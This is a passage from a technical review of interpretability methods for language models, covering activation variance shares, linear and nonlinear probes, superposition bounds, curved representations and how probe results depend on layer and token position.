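The first two terms each belong to one fact. The residual is the variance that no linear function of the two facts can explain. The covariance term belongs to both facts. It is zero if the facts are uncorrelated or if the model writes them along perpendicular directions, but otherwise any rule for splitting it between them is a convention.

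Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted this kind of regression with all 63 symbols of the tree. At the third token in layer 2, the current token accounted for 34.3% of the variance and the hidden symbol above the two previous tokens for 48.6%. All the symbols together explained 86.7%, and their individual shares add up to nearly this total. At the sixteenth token in layer 3, the individual shares add up to about 80%, but the symbols together explain only about 72%, so the covariance terms are no longer negligible. In this regression, a hidden symbol gets a share of exactly zero if its apparent score is entirely due to its correlation with other symbols.

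When components are orthogonal by construction, their shares of variance can be added, because there is no covariance to divide among them. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separates a token's activation into components for the word itself, its part of speech, and the interaction of the two. In the deepest layer of Pythia 1.4B, these accounted for 18.8%, 2.4% and 6.8% of the variance, for a total of 28%. The other 72% comes mostly from the context in which the word appears.

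Learned facts about people usually overlap more than this, because a person's identity determines all the other facts. In Massoli and colleagues' models, differences between individuals accounted for 0.66 to 0.76 of the variance at the last loop, after correction for chance. People with different employers are different people, so this figure already includes the variance that goes with employer. Adding a separate share for employer would count that variance twice. To partition the variance, we would have to assign the differences between employers to employer and count only the differences among people at the same employer as identity.

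## Why equally well-learned facts take unequal shares

In Massoli and colleagues' models, the activation share of the stored facts fell as the number of people grew, although the facts stayed just as readable. A larger share therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a fact better, but it could still show that the fact matters more to the model's computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training networks in which every feature mattered equally.

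Each network had to compute several features of its input, with a separate output for each. Lampinen and colleagues' measure, "representation variance explained", is the activation share, except that they fitted the regression on one set of inputs and scored it on another, so it can fall below zero. They made the features statistically independent so that the same variance was not counted for two features. These features are not learned facts, because the input determines them, but that also let the researchers check that a network had learned each one.

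### One bit against the parity of four

The first networks were small MLPs that received a list of random bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Parity is hard because even knowing three of the four bits gives no information about the answer. The remaining bits were noise.

By the end of training, the networks output both features correctly for every held-out input. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%. Both outputs are linear readouts of this layer, so a probe could recover either feature from it.

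The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately. A linear readout could recover it with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. Yet the variance explained by the feature kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were improving fastest at parity. Lampinen and colleagues always divided by the total variance at the end of training, so a shrinking denominator did not cause this growth.

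The variance a feature explained also depended on the other features in the training task. In networks with four outputs, adding easy features reduced the variance explained by the others, while adding hard ones tended to increase the variance explained by simpler features. A fact's share can therefore change because the model has learned something else.

### Learning order and the many ways to compute parity

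The easy feature dominated even when the networks learned it second, though by a smaller margin than when they learned it first. To test whether learning order explained the dominance, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on parity alone before adding the easy feature. Parity started with more variance, but the easy feature overtook it soon after being added.

Another reason for the gap is that a network can compute parity in several ways, all of which involve intermediate results that also vary. An invented layer with three units shows the effect, using the parity of two bits instead of four:

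| Unit | Value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The easy bit | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 if at least one of the two other bits is 1 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 if both of the other bits are 1 | 0.1875 |
| Total | | 0.625 |

Unit 2 minus unit 3 gives the parity exactly, so a probe recovers both features perfectly. The easy bit's activation share is 0.25/0.625, or 40%. When the parity is odd, units 2 and 3 are always (1, 0). When it is even, they are (0, 0) or (1, 1), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). The difference between the two averages contributes a variance of 0.125, so parity's share is 20%. The other 40% separates two zeros from two ones, which have the same parity. The two bits behind the hard feature therefore account for 60% of the layer's variance, but only a third of that counts towards the feature's share.

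To include such intermediate results, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four relevant bits, a regression that can capture any function of those bits. When the networks had learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance than the four bits did. The gap disappeared when the networks had learned parity first, and sometimes the four bits explained slightly more.

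Lampinen and colleagues concluded that learning order and the variety of possible computations together explain the gap. However, the comparison somewhat favours the hard feature, because 16 combinations can spread over 15 dimensions while the easy feature has only one. Even in untrained networks, the 16 combinations explained more variance than the easy feature.

### Prevalence, position and the number of values

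Rare features also tended to explain less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, even though the networks output both without error. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in only 10%. They attribute the difference to common features getting more training updates, so that the networks learn them earlier.

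Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. A feature present in a proportion $p$ of inputs has variance

$$p\,(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. If a network wrote both features equally strongly, the rare one would still explain only 36% as much variance as the common one. The same applies to yes-or-no facts such as whether a person won a Nobel Prize, whose share depends on how many laureates are on the researcher's list.

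Lampinen and colleagues then trained small transformers with two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that reports the features one after another. They measured the shares at the end of the encoder and again just before each output:

| Task | Training runs | Larger shares at the end of the encoder | Larger shares just before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features of a 40-letter string | 128 | Features that involve more letters, and simpler ones | Simpler features, and those reported earlier |
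| Five features of nested brackets, up to 10 levels deep | 32 | Maximum nesting depth | Type of the first bracket |
| Features of English sentences from a simple grammar | 32 | Sentence structure | Identity of two of the nouns |

The ranking of features could change completely within a single network. For the brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder's activations. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket explained substantially more than any structural feature, although identifying it requires no analysis of structure. The transformers did not learn all the bracket features perfectly, but a feature's share showed no clear correlation with its accuracy across runs. Accuracy varied little between runs, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

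In the English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. Emotional tone, which had three values, explained more than tense, which had two. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because every possible value needs its own output. The ceiling on activation share is also higher for features with more values, because a feature with two values can move the average activation only along a line, while one with 50 can spread the averages over 49 dimensions. A person's employer could therefore have a larger share than their sex just because there are more employers.

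### Smaller and reversed gaps

Easy features did not always have the larger share. The effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, parity had a slightly larger share than the easy feature in fully trained MLPs. The easy feature still dominated earlier in training, when the networks were already right about parity 90 to 95% of the time. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature kept the larger share. Dropout made little difference to the ranking in the transformers trained on letter strings.

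The clearest reversal came from image networks trained to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Convolutional networks without residual connections had the strongest bias towards colour, which a single pixel can reveal. ResNets, which have residual connections, had a strong bias towards shape, even though they also learned colour first and shape last.

The bias towards shape was fragile too. It weakened when the ResNets had to sort each property into two classes instead of ten. When the researchers also added two irrelevant objects to each image, the ResNets favoured colour and texture. If adding irrelevant objects to the input can reverse the order of the shares, no fixed correction for difficulty could make shares comparable across networks.

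### What a low share hides

A feature with a small share can still fully control an output. In one of the MLPs, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the predicted activations with a feature present and with it absent, then shifted each test input's activation by positive or negative multiples of that difference. They could flip the network's output for either feature on every input without changing its output for the other. Parity needed a smaller change than the easy feature because the activations for its two values were closer together.

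Many common analyses would still miss parity or understate its role because they treat variance as a sign of importance. The follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, written mainly for neuroscientists, discusses three of these analyses.

Unequal shares affect principal component analysis most directly, because it ranks directions by variance. In the MLPs, the first two components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing of parity. When the researchers kept only these two components, the easy feature could still be read perfectly, but accuracy on parity fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed parity into even later components. A plot of the first two components of a language model's activations could similarly show people's nationalities but not their employers, even if the model had learned both.

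Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between activations for different inputs within each of two networks, then correlates the two sets of distances. By this measure, networks trained on both features were very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on parity. Some networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy features more than they resembled each other. This is possible because networks can compute the same hard feature through different intermediate results. In the three-unit example, another network might have one unit for "only the first bit is 1" and another for "only the second". Parity would have the same share, but the remaining variance would separate different inputs than in the original network.

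Regression between two systems has the same problem. Neuroscientists often measure how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's and use that as the upper limit for a model. If two brains compute the same thing through incompatible intermediate results, neuroscientists who use this limit are treating part of the computation as noise. A model could then reach the limit without being able to do the hard part of the task.

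Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem either. The MLP's last hidden layer had 64 units, but its two outputs can depend on at most two directions in that layer, so most of the directions counted would have no effect on behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues object to treating the high-variance features as the whole explanation. They don't conclude that variance is useless, since the easy feature does control one of the outputs.

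Shares can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of finished MLPs to predict a label that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both were strong predictors.

### Linear maps and pretraining frequency

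Recalling learned facts does not require unequal shares either. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall facts from subject vectors that contain one block for each relation, all of the same length. A small MLP then selects the block for the relation in the question, and the design treats all relations, such as birthplace and employer, the same way.

There is less evidence about why real language models depart from such a design, and most of it comes from a measure that is not a share of variance. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied linear relational embeddings, which approximate the model's own route from a subject to an answer. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the activation at the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ the final-layer activation from which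 the model produces "trumpet". The layers in between are nonlinear, but for some relations a single linear map comes close for almost every subject:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ contains derivatives, which measure how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when a coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged these derivatives over eight examples of each relation. They also fitted a scaling factor, $\beta$, because the averaged derivatives underestimate the change.

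They used two scores. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same first token as the model. Causality is how often an edit to the subject's activation, calculated from the map, changes the model's answer to that of another subject, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". These scores differ from the two variance measures in several ways:

| | Decoding R² | Activation share | Linear relational map |
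|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights come from | Regression on true values | Regression on true values | Derivatives of the model's computation |
| What the score compares | Predicted and true values | Predicted and actual activations | The map's answers, or the effects of edits, with the model's answers |
| Unit | Fraction of the fact's variance | Fraction of the activations' variance | Fraction of cases |
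| Effect of writing the fact along a low-variance direction | None, without a penalty | Lowers the score | None, if later layers amplify that direction |

A relation could therefore have a perfect causality score and a tiny activation share. A high score for a frequent relation is evidence that the model handles it linearly, but not that the relation takes up much of the variance.

Merullo and colleagues used 24 factual relations and searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for sequences containing both a subject and its object. In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the two occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

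For OLMo-7B, average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held early and late in training. They are averages over a whole relation, so a particular fact need not become linear once it has appeared that many times. Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps.

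Recall and linearity can differ widely. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. At one point in training, the gap was reversed for the country a food comes from, with causality at 65% and accuracy at only 42%. In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

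Merullo and colleagues could not retrain the models on altered text, so they do not claim that frequency causes linearity. Later results suggest frequency is only part of the explanation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and found that faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with object frequency. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted words as co-occurring if they appeared anywhere in the same document.

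Faithfulness is also easier to inflate. On prompts about where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match it without distinguishing the universities. Two relations about years initially scored a perfect 1.0 because both the map and the model produced a blank space before the year. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

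The answer's prominence when the model had no information about the relation was a better predictor of faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues converted each subject's activation into a ranking of words, using the neutral prompt "… is known for" and derivatives averaged over other entities of the same type. The rank of the right word (the one the model gives when asked about the relation) correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. Faithfulness was 0.88 for a country's capital, which the country's activation readily yields, and 0.07 for the name of a person's father, which the person's activation seldom yields.

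A good map may also capture something broader than its relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract general properties such as "country of X", which applies to both capital cities and foods. A well-represented relation may therefore score well because of a property that many relations share, and such a property could also explain a large activation share.

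### Shares and later learning

The classifiers that preferred the easy feature suggest that prominent facts are easier for a model to build on. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, report a similar pattern in eleven language models. They took relations the models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the models to give these words as the emblems of some of the places, without mentioning continents. A model that has learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab can work out the emblem of Munich only if it uses the fact that both cities are in Europe.

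Across 70 relations, success on new subjects correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original answer before fine-tuning. Its correlation with how well the model could recall the original answer was lower, at 0.63 to 0.74. After controlling for recall, subject frequency, and the numbers of subjects and answers, the correlation with probe performance was still 0.70 to 0.82.

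Mehri and Schütze attribute this to linear readability, but their probe received only the 16 leading principal components of the activations. A fact along a low-variance direction would score badly on this test even if a probe given all the components could read it perfectly. The result may therefore show that facts along high-variance directions generalise better, rather than that linearly readable facts do. Repeating the experiment with all the components and reporting activation shares would help separate the two explanations.

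### Comparing two groups of facts

Suppose a model recalls people's countries of birth and their employers equally well, but at a given layer and token, country accounts for 10% of the variance in activations and employer for 2%. Then the activations there differ more between countries than between employers. Principal component analysis will probably show country in an earlier component than employer, and a classifier trained on these activations may well rely more on country when both facts would help.

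We can't infer from employers' smaller share that the model learned them less well, or that it relies on them less when it answers questions about them. We also don't know what causes the gap. Countries may appear more often in the training text, or the model may have learned them earlier. Unlike the features in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, country of birth is also correlated with many other things, including native language and the spelling of names, so its 10% includes variance that those also explain. There are more employers than countries, which narrows the gap.

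A fairer comparison would measure both facts for the same people, at the same layer and token. It would also match the facts for the number and frequency of their values, and subtract the share obtained by chance when those values are shuffled. If a gap remains, checkpoints from earlier in training can show whether the model learned one fact first. Separating the effect of order from that of frequency would require training models on text in which each varies independently.

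## Facts a linear probe misses

In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, parity accounted for a small share of the activation variance, but a probe could still read it perfectly. Other facts are present in the activations but have a low decoding R², because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. The model may represent too many features in the same space, or it may encode the fact in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

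### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that an invented model with a two-dimensional residual stream records how prominent a person is as a musician, a politician and an athlete. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and nobody has more than two of these careers. The model writes the values $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ along three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

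The dot product of any two of these directions is −½, so a probe along the musician direction returns

$$a_1 \cdot x = z_1 - \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac12 z_3$$

The probe's output is 0.6 both for someone with a value of 1 as a musician and 0.8 as a politician, and for someone with a value of 0.6 as a musician and no other career. Changing the probe's direction can remove the effect of either politics or sport, but not both, because there are only two dimensions.

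A nonlinear decoder can recover all three values exactly. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, and an activation between the musician and politician directions can only come from those two careers. Its two coordinates then determine the two values. If each pair of careers is equally common and the values are spread evenly, the best linear probe for each career has a decoding R² of 0.83, compared with 1 for the nonlinear decoder.

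Linear probes miss more as the number of features grows. If the features are uncorrelated, the decoding R² values of their best linear probes cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, however the model encodes the features. (The R² values for the careers add up to 2.5 in two dimensions because the careers are correlated. A person who has two of them never has the third.) If the people in a dataset differ in 40,960 uncorrelated features and the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the average R² is at most 0.1, even with unlimited data. The model can encode some features more strongly than others, so a few may have an R² close to 1 while most have an R² close to 0.

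*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if some linear decoder can recover it with an R² close to 1, and in non-linear superposition if recovering it takes a non-linear decoder.

### The cost of linear readout

For any number of features, a probe vector $b_i$ returns

$$b_i \cdot x = (b_i \cdot a_i)\, z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (b_i \cdot a_j)\, z_j$$

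The sum on the right is the interference. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a model needs to recover every feature to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ on every input, when at most $k$ of its $m$ features are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| Decoder | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | $k \log(m/k)$ is enough |
| Linear | $k^2 \log m$ is enough |
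| Linear | at least $(k^2/\log k)\,\log(m/k)$ is necessary |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

The linear result contains $k^2$ because interference from active features adds up. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the dot product of any two is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can shift a readout by at most $\varepsilon$. Making the directions this close to perpendicular takes about $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

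Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement does much better. With too few dimensions, some probe vector has a sizeable dot product with the directions of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those dot products have the same sign, so an input that activates these $k$ features makes the readout wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. For yes-or-no features, the lower bound on the number of dimensions stays the same even if the probe includes a constant and a standard activation function.

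Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas. With a million features, of which 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. The paper sets the unknown constants to 1, so both numbers are only rough guides.

When a model holds very many facts, their total number matters much less than how many are active in the same activation. By the same formula, going from a million features to a billion raises the linear requirement from 20,000 dimensions to about 35,000. Keeping a million features but doubling the number active from 100 to 200 raises it to about 64,000. This fits Massoli and colleagues' finding that facts about 100,000 people were as readable as facts about 20,000, since each person still had the same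 number of attributes. The last token of a famous name could be harder to read, because the early layers add many associations to it at once.

These are worst-case results. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they require one linear map to work for every combination of $k$ features, and that average accuracy can behave differently. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), a number of dimensions proportional to $k$ is enough if the readout only has to succeed with high probability. Overlap can even help when features tend to occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do. A probe could therefore have a good average score and still fail on some combinations.

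### New combinations of known features

Suppose we train a probe to pick out people whose musician value, $z_1$, is above 0.5. The training set contains musicians who are also politicians and politicians who are also athletes, but nobody who is both a musician and an athlete. The weights $(1,\ 1/\sqrt3)$ cancel the politician value and give $z_1 - z_3$, where $z_3$ is the athlete value. This classifies everyone in the training set correctly, because the result is $z_1$ for every musician and negative for every athlete.

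A new person with a value of 0.9 as a musician and 0.6 as an athlete scores 0.3, so the probe misses them. If the values are spread evenly, the probe misses three quarters of the prominent musicians who are also athletes, but it never labels someone a prominent musician who isn't one.

This toy example comes from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, except for the careers. They write the first feature twice as strongly, which makes it easier to read. With the same angles, their formula gives 75% accuracy on the new combination, and all the errors are again false negatives.

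They also ran larger simulations, with up to 10,000 features and typically ten active at once. The target feature occurred only with partners from one half of the list in training, and only with partners from the other half in testing. The probe had to predict whether the target's value was above 0.5, so guessing would be right about half the time.

They compared the linear probe with sparse coding, which takes each activation separately and searches for a small set of features that reproduces it. Sparse coding needs a dictionary, a list of the features' directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the linear probe was 68% accurate on the new combinations, while sparse coding with a learned dictionary was 88% accurate. In another set of runs, with up to 500 features, the linear probe was 83% accurate and sparse coding 92%. When sparse coding used the true directions instead of a learned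 dictionary, its accuracy stayed at about 97% even with 10,000 features, so the activations still contained what the linear probe missed.

The hard part of sparse coding is learning the dictionary. With thousands of features, the learned directions were so inaccurate that sparse coding did worse than the linear probe. The linear probe also did better on its one target than on features in general. With 10,000 features, its AUROC for the target was about 0.93, while the correlation between linear readouts and true values averaged 0.07 across all features. One successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model's other facts are linearly readable.

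Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations, even though they are nonlinear and learn their own dictionary. When ten of 5,000 features were active, one standard type of autoencoder switched on about 120 features, of which only about one was correct.

In the conference proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the autoencoder's encoder, which has to find the active features in a single pass. In the full text they blame the dictionary. When they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with the separate search for each activation, results barely improved, which favours the dictionary explanation, at least in these simulations.

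There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These tests did not hold out any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds them out, so we don't know how often linear probes fail this way on learned facts. Researchers could test this by training a birthplace probe on groups including Norwegian politicians and French musicians, then trying it on Norwegian musicians.

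### Curved encodings

A linear probe can also miss a fact that the model represents along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models represent cyclic time as circles, historical time as open curves and maps as curved sheets.

Suppose a model represents a person's month of birth as one of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. If the label is a number from 1 to 12, a linear probe's decoding R² cannot exceed 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but eleven apart as numbers. Probes for the sine and cosine of the angle would both reach an R² of 1. The activation determines the month exactly, so the lower R² comes from coding the months as 1 to 12.

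Researchers usually don't know the right coding in advance. The Manifold Probe, which *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* introduced, learns it from the data. A manifold here is a curve or a surface. For a fact $z$, such as a release date, the method assumes that the activation is the sum of a point on the curve and unrelated content, and describes the curve as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

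Each $f$ is a smooth function of the date, and each $u$ is a direction in the residual stream. The first step is to find the function that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a function equal to zero everywhere would score best. The method then finds the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It finds each direction $u$ by regressing the activations on the corresponding function, the same reverse regression that gives the activation share.

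The paper applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on Llama-2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books, and 17,381 places in the United States. At each layer, it added functions until they no longer predicted held-out items better than the mean. The functions' readability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

For release dates, the best function at every layer was almost exactly the year, so an ordinary probe for the year missed little. For places, the best function had a higher R² than latitude or longitude, and three functions consistently stood out.

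To interpret the functions at layer 16, the paper took the top five for dates and the top 32 for places, then rotated each set so that each function was close to zero over most of its range. The date functions separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, and many place functions picked out individual states. This resembles the country-membership objection, that a probe gets its map from regional labels. However, the rotation favours functions that cover a small area.

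The paper also tested whether moving an activation along the curve changes the model's answer. It fitted a three-dimensional curve at each layer and selected 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. At the last token of the title, it changed the activation to

$$x + 100\,\phi(z)$$

for each of 70 target years $z$. It then measured how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target.

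Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the date was still readable there. By then, attention has presumably already carried the date to the end of the prompt. Steering barely changed how often the model completed the prompt with any year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses something the curve captures. It is weaker evidence that the bends in the curve matter, because it compared steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along a straight line.

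Even when a smooth curve fits the data, the points between known values may also not mean anything. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving along the curves for colour and temperature changed the model's output smoothly. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested the well-known circle of weekdays and found evidence for seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. A probe that fits a curve may therefore identify the weekdays correctly and still give a misleading picture of what lies between them.

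### Computing with encrypted facts

A model could in principle use a fact without storing it in a form a linear probe can read. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no fact $b$ about each person, a network stores a random bit $r$ and a second bit $c$, which is 1 if $b$ and $r$ differ and 0 if they match. Neither stored bit is correlated with $b$, so a linear probe has a decoding R² of zero.

The network can still compute with the fact. To determine whether two people differ in $b$, it computes whether their $c$ bits differ and whether their $r$ bits differ. Together, the two resulting bits contain the answer in the same masked form, so the network never has to unmask $b$ for either person.

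A small nonlinear probe could easily recover this fact, because $r$ is the key and is stored alongside $c$. Lampinen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computations on encrypted data. Decrypting the encrypted result of each step gives what that step would have produced on the original data. A system built this way could use a fact throughout a computation, while a probe without the key would have no practical way of finding it.

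Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. They do not suggest that neural networks encrypt their facts. The transformer architecture gives a more specific reason to expect linearly readable facts. Each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream, so the next layer can use such a fact in a single step.

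### More expressive probes

A small neural network used as a probe could recover the facts in the careers, circle-of-months and encrypted-bit examples. Whether it finds more than a linear probe in practice depends partly on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and two-layer probes on misconceptions and concepts in mathematics. With 565 examples, the two-layer probe scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples of a different task, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tie between the two kinds of probe on a few hundred names is therefore weak evidence that a fact is encoded linearly.

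Larger gains from two-layer probes seem to be uncommon. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model and task, and in five of them only a two-layer probe could recover the answer. In other cases, adding a vector to the activations made the model perform the task, but none of the decoders could read the answer. Some of these failures may come from the test, because the probes were tested on inputs they had not seen, and in a task such as naming a country's capital, most of the answers would also be new to them.

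A nonlinear probe can also do worse than a linear one for reasons unrelated to the language model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) defines the "linear separability gap" as a nonlinear probe's accuracy minus a linear probe's. For identifying a word's dictionary form, the paper describes the nonlinear probe as better in one place and as 20 to 50 points worse in another. That probe had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of words, so a negative gap could simply mean that the probe was too narrow.

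The opposite risk is that an expressive probe learns the task itself. With enough examples, a neural network can learn parity from the raw input bits, so a high score on a model's activations would not show that the model had computed parity. The same can happen with learned facts. If the activation contains only a person's city of birth, a probe trained to predict whether that city is on the coast could learn from its training set which cities are coastal, and then score well on new people even if the model had never learned this. Linear probes can also do this to some extent, and controls on probe capacity can help detect it. The risk is much smaller for an invented person's employer, which no probe could work out from the name alone.

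Mehri and Schütze's emblem experiments suggested that a fact a linear probe misses may also be one that the model can't easily build on. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest this. Each wrong answer can be traced back to a corresponding original answer. For example, a wrong "zebra" for Munich corresponds to "Asia". These corresponding answers were more often among the linear probe's top answers than among the original model's top answers.

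## Choosing the layer, the token and the context

A linear probe can also miss a fact because it reads the wrong activation. Moving the probe to another layer or token can change its score considerably, and adding a conversation before the question can reverse a truth probe's classifications.

### Layer curves

Probe scores for learned facts typically rise through the first half of the network's layers and then level off, as they did for Gurnee and Tegmark. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they probed five models for facts about people. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the probe ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on. The average was 0.44 at the starting vectors and 0.69 at the best layer. The starting score is high partly because names carry a lot of information about the answers and some answers are much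 more common than others.

The rise fits the account in which early and middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. The plateau likely occurs because a fact stays readable until a later layer cancels it or adds something that overlaps with it, and because later layers add relatively little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model and stayed low until the last few layers.

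Some curves dip in the last layers, where the model prepares to predict the next token, because the token after a name is seldom the fact. Ravfogel and colleagues found an extreme case in a one-layer model that had memorised its training sentences almost perfectly. A linear readout of the subject's starting vectors ranked the right token first in 71% of cases, but a readout after the layer did so in only 52%.

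On a plateau, where ten neighbouring layers score almost the same, small random differences decide which layer scores best. Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer roughly 50 to 80% of the way through the network, but it falls in that range for only four of their 25 combinations of model and category. For eleven, it is the last layer.

Some of the variation may be real, because different kinds of information become readable at different depths. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.1 could detect surface properties such as tense in early layers, while scores for truth peaked in the middle layers. In Ravfogel and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, the best layer was 12 of 40 for programming languages and 40 of 40 for buildings.

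A comparison between two groups of facts can therefore depend entirely on the layer. Here are invented decoding R² values for one model:

| | Facts about people | Facts about companies | People's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Layer 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Best layer for each group | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |

At layer 10 the two groups are equally readable, but at layer 20 the facts about people score three times as high. The last row shows how readable each group is anywhere in the network, which is a reasonable measure but doesn't describe any single layer. Plotting both curves across layers avoids having to choose between these comparisons.

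### The name, the full stop and the end of the prompt

The last token of a chat prompt is the same piece of formatting for every question, so its starting vector contains no information about the question, whereas the last token of a name can draw on the whole name. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes at this last prompt token to predict whether a model knows an answer. Their AUROC was about 0.5 (chance) at the start of the network, rose until about the middle and then levelled off, with its peak 50 to 69% of the way through.

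The end of the prompt also contains different information from the name. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) probed the position just before a model names the second of two related entities, such as an actor's child. The probes were trained on five examples per relation and had to identify which of five relations the text expressed. They were right about 90% of the time when given everything the attention heads wrote at that position, but only about 65% of the time when given just the part that came from the first entity's last token. Much of the information at the end of the prompt is therefore about what the text is asking for. A probe for birthplace could work at a person's name but fail at the end of a question about their employer.

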